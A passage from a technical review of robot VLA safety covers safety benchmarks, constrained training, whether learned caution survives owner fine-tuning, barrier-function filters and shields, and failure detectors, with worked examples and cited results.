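A policy can also complete a harmless task in a harmful way, for example by pushing a glass off the table while fetching a plate. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for such cases in two popular simulated benchmarks without changing the tasks. It records each episode and then checks it against up to eight rules, including limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 millimetres on the movement of other objects and 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

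An episode counted as safe if the robot broke none of the rules that applied. On the tabletop tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes and was safe in 77.6%. OpenVLA-7B, a much less skilled model, was safe in 77.4%. GR00T N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but it was safe in only 72.0% of episodes. Even the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes.

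Results were worse on the kitchen tasks, where between 38.0% and 55.8% of successful episodes broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. A manufacturer that trained only on successful attempts would therefore still be training on many unsafe ones.

Not every breach is serious, since nudging a neighbouring cup by 6 millimetres is enough. Fan and colleagues therefore also measured severity. For a rule with an upper limit, the score is:

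$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ x - \tau)}{s - \tau}\right)$$

Here x is the highest value in the episode, τ is the limit and s is a level the researchers chose to represent a severe breach. For contact force, τ is 200 newtons and s is 400, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst breach, or 0 if it is safe.

By this measure, skill may make some difference. VLA-Adapter, which succeeded in 97.6% of episodes, had an average severity of 0.104, compared with 0.174 for OpenVLA-7B. Dividing each average by the model's share of unsafe episodes gives roughly 0.58 and 0.77 per unsafe episode, so the less skilled model's breaches were also more severe. But these are only two models, and the severity levels are conventions, so a score of 0.5 for tilting a cup does not mean the same amount of harm as 0.5 for hitting a shelf.

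These figures compare different models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning made any one model less safe. The simulated scenes also contain no people.

Safety improved when the training included information about safety. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train π0.5 with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on one set of tabletop tasks.

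## Does a safety constraint learned in training survive later training?

A safety constraint learned in training may not survive later training that leaves it out. On a real robot arm, retraining for task success alone made a small controller run into joint limits it had learned to avoid. A brief literature search found no study of whether the same happens to a VLA fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations.

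The question has become practical because researchers can now train safety directly into a VLA's weights, and an owner's fine-tuning changes those weights.

### How constrained learning works

Constrained learning is reinforcement learning that seeks the highest reward for which the expected cost stays below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le b, \qquad J_c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

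Here θ stands for the policy's weights, J_r for the expected total reward, c for the cost at moment t, and b for the limit. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later moments a little less weight.

Many methods enforce the limit by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. They raise the weight while the average cost is above the limit and lower it when the average cost is below. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains VLAs this way inside a learned video model, so collisions during training happen only in predicted images. Its limit is 0.2, and each update changes the weight by 0.05 times the difference between the average cost and the limit. An average cost of 0.6 raises the weight by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and an average cost of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005.

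The cost, the limit and the price exist only in the training software, so an owner's later behaviour-cloning run contains none of the three.

The limit also applies to an average. If it allows an average of one violation per episode, a robot that breaks the rule a hundred times in one episode and never in the next 99 meets it exactly. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training makes safety a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot runs.

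### Safety training for VLAs

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained learning to SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitating expert behaviour in simulation. They trained it further in simulated houses to find objects, pick them up, or do both. One cost, for damage to the surroundings, was 1 at each step where the robot moved or turned one unrelated object beyond a threshold, and 2 where it disturbed several. Another was 1 whenever the robot had a collision that could damage it.

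Zhang and colleagues wanted every episode to be free of breaches, but reinforcement learning could not solve that problem directly, so they limited the average cost of breaches instead. They set the limit at 20% of the cost that an earlier training method without a safety term had settled at. The resulting policy reduced the total cost of breaches by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, and they report a 3.85% improvement in task success. Neither of the two costs used in training covers people, so a robot that has learned not to knock over a vase still has no reason to slow down beside a child.

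In September 2026, Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, proposed replacing the average with a judgement about each situation. Their method starts from a safety margin, written ℓ, which is positive when a state is safe and negative when the robot is breaking a rule. It then estimates the worst margin the robot would meet if it behaved as safely as possible from now on:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

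A fast arm five centimetres from a glass has a positive margin because it has not touched anything, but V is negative if the arm can no longer stop in time. A second network, the safety critic, is trained to estimate this kind of value for each action. When the critic classifies the policy's action as safe, training changes the policy only to improve the task reward. Otherwise, training changes the policy's action only to raise the critic's estimate.

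The margins come from a vision-language model, which scores each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. Neither this model nor the critic runs on the finished robot.

Tayal and Nambi compared the methods in five simulated environments. On the household fetching task, the average cost per episode was 14.1 for a VLA without safety training, 8.98 with SafeVLA and 5.50 with ShieldVLA. The robots fetched the object without any breach in 15%, 34% and 49% of episodes respectively. Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduced cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA. That average appears to count the cost in one environment as zero, but their results table gives 1.3, which makes the average reduction about 47%.

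ShieldVLA's cost also stayed below SafeVLA's when the colours and lighting of the scenes were changed. The learned caution can therefore survive changes in a scene's appearance, but the weights were fixed in these tests, so it remains open whether the caution can survive further training. Since the robot runs without the critic, nothing else would compensate if the policy lost its caution.

### Protecting the weights that matter

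Elastic weight consolidation is a common way to reduce forgetting without old recordings. It adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value. F sets the stiffness of each spring, and λ scales the stiffness of all of them. To calculate F, the software samples situations and actions from the old task and averages the squared gradient of the actions' log-probability with respect to each weight. These averages measure how strongly each weight affects the probability of those actions, and they form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix described earlier for refusals. A weight that hardly affects the actions gets a loose spring and can change freely.

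The formula contains no cost term, so it protects whatever the old policy did in the sampled situations, safe or not. It can also leave cautious behaviour unprotected if the sample omits the situations that call for it. In the two-weight policy, speed is w₀ + w₁h, where h is 1 near a person and 0 otherwise, and the factory weights are 0.8 and −0.6. If the manufacturer samples only empty rooms, h is always 0, so w₁ has no effect on the sampled actions and its F is zero.

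Now the owner demonstrates at 0.8 metres per second while standing beside the arm, as in Case B. Training can match her speed at no penalty by keeping w₀ at 0.8 and raising w₁ from −0.6 to 0. The robot then no longer slows down for people, but it moves exactly as before in an empty room, so any test of its old task would show no forgetting.

Sampling scenes with people would give w₁ a spring too, but that doesn't prevent the drift in Case A, where the owner records at 1.0 metres per second in an empty room. Her recordings raise w₀ and don't change w₁, so every 0.1 added to the speed in an empty room also adds 0.1 to the speed near a person, however large λ is. To keep the old speed near people, w₁ would have to fall as w₀ rises, and separate springs on the two weights don't make it fall. A penalty on combinations of weights could, but a VLA has far too many pairs of weights to store a value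 for each.

### Speed limits on damaged robots

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed comparison of safety and forgetting. It tested eight algorithms in three simulations, with five random seeds each, using much simpler robots than a household VLA.

In one simulation, a two-legged runner earned reward for moving forward, but each time step above a speed limit of 3.21 metres per second counted as one violation. After every million time steps, the researchers removed its front or back leg or repaired the damage. The runner went through eight of these million-step phases and experienced each condition at least twice. The researchers did the same in another simulation with a four-legged ant, removing two legs at a time and setting the limit at 2.62 metres per second. Each simulation's speed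 limit stayed the same throughout.

In the remaining simulation, a robot arm practised closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer, then repeated the sequence, spending two million steps at a time on each task. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its target, and the cost at each moment was the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if it lay flat.

Some of the algorithms use constrained learning. One of them, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), makes only small updates, chosen to keep the expected cost below the limit. The others start from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with no safety term. The researchers added consolidation to PPO, and in a version called Safe EWC they also subtracted five times the cost from the reward.

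Ignoring a small deduction for effort, the runner's reward per step is its speed in metres per second, minus this penalty if it breaks the limit. At 3.2 metres per second it earns 3.2 points per step, while at 5 it earns 5 − 5 = 0. It earns more by breaking the limit only above about 8.2 metres per second.

| Algorithm | Runner: cost | Runner: forgetting | Ant: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
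| PPO | 7,368 | 0.24 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with consolidation | 6,423 | 0.24 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Consolidation weighted by cost | 6,294 | 0.22 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CPO | 496 | 0.59 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag (constrained) | 831 | 0.28 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID (constrained) | 577 | 0.24 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
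| PPO with replay | 667 | 0.17 | not run | not run | not run |

The forgetting score is the drop in reward between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of what the robot had gained by training. A score of 0.24 means it lost about a quarter of its gain. Cost is the total recorded during training, so it measures how safely the robot behaved while learning, not how safe the finished policy is. Replay ran out of memory on the ant and the arm.

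Consolidation alone did almost nothing to improve safety. The runner's cost was 6,423, compared with 7,368 for plain PPO, a difference within the variation between seeds. The ant's average cost rose along with its reward, because an ant that runs better breaks the speed limit more often. The cost penalty reduced the runner's cost to 393 and the ant's to 312.

PPO with consolidation never trained on the cost, so it had no constraint to forget. Its high cost shows that protecting a policy's old behaviour does not make the policy safer. The runner and ant tasks reward speed but penalise exceeding a speed limit, so a robot that has forgotten how to run looks safe because it is too slow to break the limit. This may explain why CPO kept the runner's cost low, at 496, despite a forgetting score of 0.59.

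The researchers also tried to let the robot forget only its unsafe behaviour. They divided each sample's contribution to F by its cost plus one. An action with no cost counted fully, while one that left the mug flat on the table counted only 1/91, so the weights behind it could change more easily. Safety hardly improved; making those weights easier to change does not push them towards safer behaviour.

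Another experiment added the penalty to the loss instead of the reward. Coursey and colleagues report a runner cost of 6,423 and suggest that the penalty was too weak. But all the reported figures match, to the last digit, those for consolidation without a penalty, so the penalty probably had no effect. The cost is a number recorded from the simulator, and adding such a number to the loss does not change the gradient that training follows.

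The earlier study *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) compared CPO, PPO with consolidation and Safe EWC on the runner and the ant. It found the same trade-off. CPO mostly respected the speed limit but forgot how to run, while PPO with consolidation, which had no penalty for speeding, remembered more but ignored the limit. Safe EWC broke the limit more often than CPO in its first training period with the intact runner, but less often in its fourth. Stronger consolidation did not reliably improve memory.

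### What happened to the mug

The arm is better evidence that a policy can forget a constraint, because CPO had trained on the mug from the beginning. Violations jumped when the task changed from closing the tap to pushing the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and jumped again when the arm returned to the button later in the sequence. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the constraint when the reward changes.

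The earlier jump may reflect inexperience rather than forgetting, since the arm had never reached for the button before and may not have learned to avoid the mug on that path. The later jump is harder to explain this way, because the arm had already practised the button task for two million steps with the mug in place. It suggests real forgetting, though the researchers show the jump only as a curve and don't give its size.

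CPO's training still included the cost signal when these jumps occurred, so the policy could relearn the constraint, and violations fell again. An owner's behaviour-cloning run has no cost signal, so nothing in it would restore a lost constraint.

Safe EWC avoided the jump, but it succeeded in only 14% of trials, against 85% for CPO. The reward penalty may have been too strong for this task. A mug lying flat subtracts 5 × 90 = 450 points from the reward at every step, and the mug stands between the arm and its target. An arm that rarely reaches past the mug will rarely knock it over, whether or not its policy retains the constraint. The absence of a jump is therefore weak evidence that consolidation preserved the constraint.

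### Retraining a real arm without the cost

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) came closer to an owner's situation in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* by removing the safety term after the first round of training. They first trained a policy in simulation to move two joints of a KUKA arm and hold the gripper at one of four targets. The reward increased as the gripper got closer to the target. If either joint reached a set limit, the episode ended with a cost. The researchers varied the joints' behaviour and added sensor noise so that the policy would also work on the real arm.

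They then continued training on the real arm, with 100 attempts of up to ten seconds for each target. They compared four ways of doing so, again with five seeds:

| Cost in later training | Consolidation | Behaviour after later training |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Arm sped up, overshot the target and reached its joint limits |
| No | Yes | Same problem |
| Yes | No | Cost within the limit on average, but worse on the other targets |
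| Yes | Yes | Cost within the limit on average, and nearly as good on the other targets |

Without the cost, the policy got slightly closer to its targets but started to run into the limits, and it did not recover during the rest of the training. Consolidation did not prevent this, which is stronger evidence than the runner results because this policy had trained on the cost before consolidation protected its weights. Leaving the cost in the later training did keep the arm safe, and consolidation then preserved the policy's performance on targets it was no longer practising.

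The safe versions also earned less reward because they approached the target more slowly, or stayed away from it when it was close to a joint limit.

The original policy also had safety failures, reaching a joint limit with some of the targets. The researchers tried only one spring stiffness, and stiffer springs might have preserved more caution. In a grasping task on the real arm, training with both the cost and consolidation raised success from 20% to 60%. But they did not try that task without the cost, so the result is not evidence about how a constraint is lost.

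This loss of safety was easy to see because the joint limits stopped the arm each time. If the policy had moved the arm closer to the limits without reaching them, the cost would have stayed at zero.

### How far the results carry over to a VLA

These experiments support the limited conclusion that a method can preserve a robot's skill while the robot breaks a safety constraint, so a low forgetting score is weak evidence of safety. It is much less certain how much caution a fine-tuned VLA would lose.

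The KUKA arm's policy is much smaller than a VLA, which is one reason for caution. It has two hidden layers of 64 units, or roughly 4,700 weights, compared with about 2.7 billion in π0.5. It also receives joint positions and distances as numbers, while a VLA has to find the person or the mug in an image. Hu and colleagues attribute large pretrained models' resistance to forgetting partly to their very large number of weights. But VLAs of that size still lost most of their old skills under imitation training, so size alone can't be relied on to protect a constraint.

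The small policies also learned everything from scratch in simulation. A VLA starts with general knowledge about objects and people, and some of its caution may depend on that knowledge rather than on the constrained training. Fine-tuning might damage this caution less, or it might damage it by degrading the VLA's perception, which could not have happened to the small policies.

Removing a robot's leg is a much more drastic change than teaching it to clear a table. In the 2025 study, Coursey and colleagues observed that a single policy could handle all the conditions when they changed only the robot's mass or friction, so mild changes may cause less forgetting. Consolidation also requires knowing when one task ends and another begins. This is hard to determine when the world changes gradually, but simple when an owner presses a button to start training.

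All of the later training in these experiments used rewards, which encouraged the KUKA arm to speed up. Behaviour cloning has no such incentive and trains the arm towards its owner's pace, which may be slower than the factory's, so the experiments may overstate how much safety is lost when a robot imitates its owner. But they may also understate it, because imitation tends to change a policy more than learning from its own attempts does.

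Even a constraint that survives fine-tuning perfectly would hold only on average, so the robot could still violate it occasionally. That may be acceptable for tilted mugs, but not for even one serious collision with a child.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to train a VLA for safety, fine-tune it on ordinary demonstrations and measure its safety again. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues still listed preserving safety as a research priority for robots that improve themselves.

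*SafeDojo* contains the nearest comparison found for a VLA. It fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on collision-free demonstrations, then used rewards to train several copies further, some with a safety cost and some without. The starting model had therefore learned from safe examples, not from a constraint. This reverses the order that matters here, in which a model is first trained with a safety constraint and then fine-tuned on an owner's demonstrations.

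The materials for the direct test already exist in simulation. Researchers could start with two versions of the same VLA, one with constrained training and one trained only for task success. They would fine-tune both on the same forty harmless demonstrations of a new household task, then return them to the original scenes. The version without safety training is essential, because fine-tuning can change a robot's cost simply by making it more or less skilled. The share of the safety advantage that survives is:

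$$R = \frac{U_1 - S_1}{U_0 - S_0}$$

U is the average cost without safety training and S is the average cost with it, before (0) and after (1) fine-tuning. In Tayal and Nambi's fetching results, U0 is 14.1 and S0 is 5.50, a difference of 8.6. If the costs after fine-tuning were 13.0 and 10.4, the difference would be 2.6 and R would be 2.6/8.6, or 0.30, so the robot would have lost 70% of its advantage. Researchers would also have to report S on its own, because if both costs rose by 5, R would still be 1 even though both robots had become more dangerous.

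The demonstrations should vary in speed and in whether people or obstacles are nearby, and a few should show deliberate caution. This would show whether caution disappears because the recordings contradict it, as in Case B, or because they don't cover it, as in Case A. Repeating the runs with LoRA, full fine-tuning and replay would show whether methods that preserve skills also preserve constraints.

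The test scenes must look the same before and after fine-tuning. When Tayal and Nambi changed only the colours in the fetching task, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 8.98 to 15.1 without any further training. A tester who compared the robot as shipped in one kitchen with the fine-tuned robot in another could mistake the effect of the kitchen's appearance for forgetting.

If R were low, a short round of renewed safety training would help explain why. In language models, as few as ten safety examples restored lost refusals. If a VLA regained its caution much faster than it first learned it, the fine-tuning probably left most of the underlying knowledge in place, and a manufacturer could add a brief safety session to every owner's training run. If relearning took as long as the original training, that repair would be too expensive, and the manufacturer would have to keep the safety cost term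 in the owner's training from the start.

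## What does an unchanged safety layer still catch?

An unchanged safety layer still stops a retrained policy from breaking any limit that the layer can measure and enforce, such as a minimum distance from a person. It does not catch a dangerous task carried out with permitted movements, or a robot that has become less careful while staying within its limits.

### How a filter corrects a command

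A safety filter, the part of the safety layer that corrects individual commands, typically includes a monitor that calculates a safety margin and a fallback that supplies a safe action, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes. In a common design, the control barrier function, the margin is a number h that depends on the state x of the robot and its surroundings. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. If the arm must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, and d is the current distance in metres, the margin is:

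$$h(x) = d - 0.5$$

Waiting until h reaches zero would be too late, because a moving arm can't stop instantly. The filter therefore limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

The constant α sets how quickly the arm may use up the remaining margin. Suppose α is 1 per second and the person stands still. The margin then shrinks at the arm's approach speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The arm may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second from 1.0 metre away, at up to 0.2 metres per second from 0.7 metres, and not at all from 0.5 metres.

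Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter chooses the one nearest to the policy's own command:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

The filter does not change a command that already meets the condition. If the arm is 0.7 metres from a person and the policy commands 0.4 metres per second towards the person and 0.3 sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

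If fine-tuning doubles the policy's approach speed from 0.2 to 0.4 metres per second, as in Case A, the filter starts correcting it at 0.9 metres instead of 0.7. Within 0.7 metres, the retrained and factory policies slow down in the same way, and neither gets closer than 0.5 metres. The person still gets less warning, because the retrained policy takes about 2.2 seconds to move from 1.5 to 0.7 metres away, while the factory policy takes 4.

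### What the guarantee depends on

The condition does not include the policy's weights, so the minimum distance holds for a factory policy, a badly retrained one or one that outputs random commands. This guarantee relies on several assumptions about the robot and the room.

The sensor readings have to be accurate and up to date. If they overestimate the distance by 0.1 metres, the arm can come within 0.4 metres of the person while the filter calculates a distance of 0.5 metres. A designer who knows the largest possible error can subtract it from every measurement, but the robot will then move more slowly.

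The filter also needs a correct model of how things move. If a child walks towards the arm at 1 metre per second, the margin shrinks even when the arm is still. At a distance of 1.0 metre, the arm would have to retreat at 0.5 metres per second to meet the condition. If there is a wall behind the arm, there may be no permitted command, which is why Gao and colleagues require a fallback when the calculation finds no solution.

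The speed cap falls as the arm approaches, so the arm must brake to stay under it. With α = 1, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second has to slow by 0.5 metres per second each second. With α = 10, the arm could still be approaching at 1 metre per second when it is 0.6 metres away, and would then have to slow by about 10 metres per second each second. An owner might undermine the assumption that the arm can brake hard enough without changing the filter, for example by teaching the robot to carry a full pot, which makes the arm slower to stop.

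A high α would also make drift harder to notice. At α = 10, the filter first corrects the factory policy at 0.52 metres and the retrained one at 0.54, a difference of 2 centimetres instead of 20.

Even perfect information about the scene does not make every episode safe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that used an exact simulator to look ahead. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. But in one combination only 63.4% of episodes were safe with the filter, up from 40.4% without it, and the filter made a few previously safe episodes unsafe.

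### Adding a filter to an existing policy

*VLSA* shows how much a barrier filter can add to a VLA without retraining it. In its AEGIS system, a vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position. The software draws one ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's gripper, and uses the distance between them as h. The correction itself takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step.

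The gripper provably cannot hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the gripper and the obstacle. In 1,600 simulated episodes using π0.5, with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path, the system raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. The share reached 77.9% when the gripper could move but not rotate.

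The remaining collisions are consistent with the proof, because its assumptions sometimes failed. The system picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or discarded too many depth points, which made the obstacle look smaller than it was. The filter also protected only the gripper, so the elbow or forearm could still hit something.

Filtering often helped the robot finish its task, because knocked-over objects no longer blocked its way. The average success rate rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, but the rate on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

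### The same shield with different policies

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a filter makes the policy's own caution unnecessary. Its shield predicts where the gripper and any object it carries will be over the next five actions. It lets the arm carry out only the actions before the first one that would bring either within 6.67 centimetres of an obstacle. If even the first action would come too close, the arm retreats briefly and looks again. The shield uses a simple distance threshold, not the barrier condition.

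They ran four policies through 900 simulated episodes each, with obstacles on a table or objects held in human hands. One was the version of π0.5 that Cui and colleagues had trained on collision-free demonstrations. The figures are the shares of episodes with at least one safety violation:

| Policy | No filter | Adapted VLSA filter | CarryOn shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original | 71.1% | 49.8% | 22.7% |
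| π0.5, safety fine-tuned | 52.6% | 37.7% | 6.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 42.0% | 17.2% |
| VLAct | 69.3% | 44.8% | 26.1% |

Safety fine-tuning alone left violations in more than half of the episodes, and the shield prevented most of them. But with the same shield, the original π0.5 had almost four times as many violations as the safety fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning on an owner's recordings weakened that safety training, an unchanged shield might let through more violations than before. The experiment did not test this, because it compared the policy only before and after safety training.

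The 52.6% is much higher than the collision rates Cui and colleagues reported for π0.5 on the same benchmark. The two studies may count breaches differently, so comparisons within the table are more reliable than comparisons between the studies.

The shield made the safety fine-tuned policy safer, mostly by turning episodes with violations into failures without them. With the shield, failures without a violation rose from about 22% of episodes to 68%, while task completions without a violation barely changed, from 25.3% to 25.6%.

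On a real robot, the shield did much better. Wang and colleagues trained a different policy to move a carrot with no obstacles present, then put an obstacle in its way. Without the shield, the robot never completed the task free of contact in 20 attempts. With it, all 20 attempts succeeded. This shows that, in one simple task, a shield can compensate for a policy that never learned to avoid obstacles, but the experiment did not test a policy that had learned to avoid them and then lost that ability.

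The shield may react too slowly around people. Filtering took 21 milliseconds on average, but perception took 171. A child walking at 1 metre per second covers 17 centimetres during perception alone, more than twice the shield's threshold.

### Dangers that distance does not measure

*CRA* (2026) notes that geometric filters usually do not distinguish objects by how dangerous they are, and Li and colleagues point out a similar gap in AEGIS.

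For example, a robot that must stay 0.5 metres from people cannot hand anyone a spoon. To allow handovers, the manufacturer has to relax the limit around the person's hand, but the relaxed limit also lets the robot hand a knife to a child.

The CarryOn shield works out the target and destination from the instruction and permits contact with both, because otherwise the robot could never pick anything up or put it down. If someone asks the robot to put a phone on a hot hob, the shield would presumably allow it, since the phone is the target and the hob is the destination. Wang and colleagues did not test such a request, but the *HazardArena* results suggest that the policy might well comply.

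The filter also does not correct a policy that becomes less careful within its limits. A policy that used to keep the arm 1.0 metre from a person's face could move it to 0.6 metres at just under 0.1 metres per second without being corrected. The filter would also miss a harder grip on an elderly person's arm or a glass set down more roughly, because a distance limit does not measure force. A force limit would catch the worst cases but would still permit any force below it.

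Some filters use a model to adjust how conservative they are in different contexts. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) used a vision-language model to set how conservative a moving robot's filter should be, based on the scene. In the earlier example, halving α near a child would reduce the speed cap at 1.0 metre from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second. The model took 0.158 seconds on average to produce a setting, but the filter still ran every 0.017 seconds with the latest one available. In cluttered scenes where all the purely geometric filters had collisions, this filter had none.

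Because that model is separate from the policy, fine-tuning the policy would not change the model's judgement. But adjusting α changes only how the robot approaches something. To keep the phone off the hob, the system has to represent the danger as a forbidden region or refuse the request before the arm moves.

### When corrections hide a worse policy

A good filter makes policies of very different quality look equally safe. *Intervention-Robust VLA* shows this on a real arm. Three π0.5 policies, each trained on a different set of demonstrations, had to put a sponge in a basket with an obstacle in the way. Without a filter, they avoided collisions in 0%, 65% and 80% of attempts. With the filter on, all three avoided collisions in every attempt.

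The policies were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't measure one policy getting worse. But if fine-tuning moved a robot from 80% to 0%, its collision record would stay just as clean as long as the filter worked. A count of the filter's corrections could reveal the change.

The concealment can carry over into the next round of training. Suppose an owner steers the arm towards herself at 0.8 metres per second while the filter limits it to 0.5. A policy trained on her recorded commands learns to command 0.8 and depends on the filter to slow the arm, whereas a policy trained on the recorded movement learns the slower speed. Zhou and colleagues warn that if the records omit corrections, a policy can look safe on its own when it succeeded only with help.

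Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to avoid actions that its safety filter would override. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), earlier studies found that a policy unaware of its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and in operation, so the policy experiences overrides and learns strategies that avoid them. Behaviour cloning on an owner's recordings normally doesn't expose the policy to overrides during training.

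### When corrections lead into unfamiliar situations

Corrections can also make a policy perform worse. Suppose every demonstration shows the arm moving straight to a basket. When an obstacle blocks that path, the filter pushes the arm upwards or to the side, where the camera view differs from anything in the recordings. The policy's next command may then be wrong, and more corrections may push the arm further from familiar positions. VLSA reports this problem with a filter that lifted the arm to heights rare in the training data. The robot avoided the obstacle but sometimes behaved erratically afterwards and failed to reach its goal.

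*Intervention-Robust VLA* measured the filter's effect on task success for both the sponge task and closing a drawer, with 20 attempts per condition. In the drawer task, the filter reduced π0.5's success rate from 45% to 5% and GR00T N1.5's from 70% to 40%.

The researchers then changed the kind of demonstrations but not the number, training every policy on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 additional ones. In one version, the additional demonstrations reached the goal by curved paths or paths shifted left or right, with no obstacle in the way. In another, an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the demonstrators went over it or around either side. With the filter on, these policies completed 65% to 90% of attempts, depending on the task and model.

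The argument for varied demonstrations is partly mathematical. Let D measure how much two collections of robot states differ, from 0 for identical collections to 2 for collections with nothing in common. If a share β of the data comes from varied demonstrations, then:

$$D(\text{mixed}, \text{filtered}) \le (1-\beta)\,D(\text{ordinary}, \text{filtered}) + \beta\,D(\text{varied}, \text{filtered})$$

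"Filtered" means the states the robot reaches with the filter on. If the ordinary demonstrations differ from these by 1.6 and the varied ones by 0.8, a mixture with β = 0.75 differs by at most 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.0. The mixture therefore covers the robot's situations better than the ordinary demonstrations alone, but this doesn't show that the robot will succeed in them.

The benefit also carried over to another task. π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of attempts after training on 100 obstacle-avoiding demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, compared with 5% after training on ordinary demonstrations alone. An owner's forty recordings of clearing a table probably follow much the same path each time, so varying the path would be an easy precaution. The filter would still be needed, because without it even the best of these policies collided in a fifth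 of attempts, and in half when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

Strong corrections can disrupt safe behaviour the policy has learned. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) added a filter to a policy that had learned to keep small drones apart when satellite positioning was unreliable. At the filter's most aggressive setting, near-collisions returned almost to their baseline rate. The filter checked only the next step and interrupted learned avoidance manoeuvres that took several steps. Its corrections were also coarse because the drones had only a limited set of actions. The disruption may be smaller for a robot arm with finer control.

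### Failure detectors that depend on the policy

Some safety layers include a learned failure detector, which raises an alarm when a task seems to be going wrong. If the detector uses the policy's internal features (the numbers the network computes from images and instructions), fine-tuning the policy can make the detector unreliable even though the detector itself has not changed.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector of this kind. A small network, trained on earlier successes and failures, reads features from the last layer of a VLA and gives each run a failure score. The developers use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. They collect scores from successful runs and choose a threshold that a new successful run should stay below with, say, 90% probability.

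That probability holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that all the runs come from the same conditions and their order makes no difference. Fine-tuning breaks this assumption because it changes the features and the robot's movements. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, not the share of failures the detector catches.

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested such a detector on a new policy. They replayed 434 runs of four VLAs recorded on real robot arms, and switched to a different task and a differently fine-tuned policy with no signal to the detector. They measured how often the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful run of the same task, where 0.5 is chance. The average fell from 0.62 before the switch to 0.536 after it.

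Changing the threshold cannot fix this. If two failed runs score 0.3 and 0.5 and two successful ones score 0.4 and 0.6, any threshold low enough to catch both failures also raises an alarm for both successes. The detector has to learn a new ranking. When the researchers refitted its last layer after every run, using the run's success or failure as the label, the average rose to 0.656, but the refitted detector did no better than the old one in the first ten runs after a switch.

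The experiment can't show how much of the decline came from the new weights, because the task changed at the same time. The effect also varied between models. With π0, the old detector's score barely changed, from 0.582 before the switch to 0.581 after. A manufacturer therefore has to check the detector on runs of the updated policy, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

Other detectors are tied even more closely to one version of the policy. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far the policy's current features are from a reference, the features of its fine-tuning data. After an owner's training run, the manufacturer would have to recalculate that reference with the new weights and decide which recordings count as normal. If the owner's fast movements become the reference, the detector may no longer flag them.

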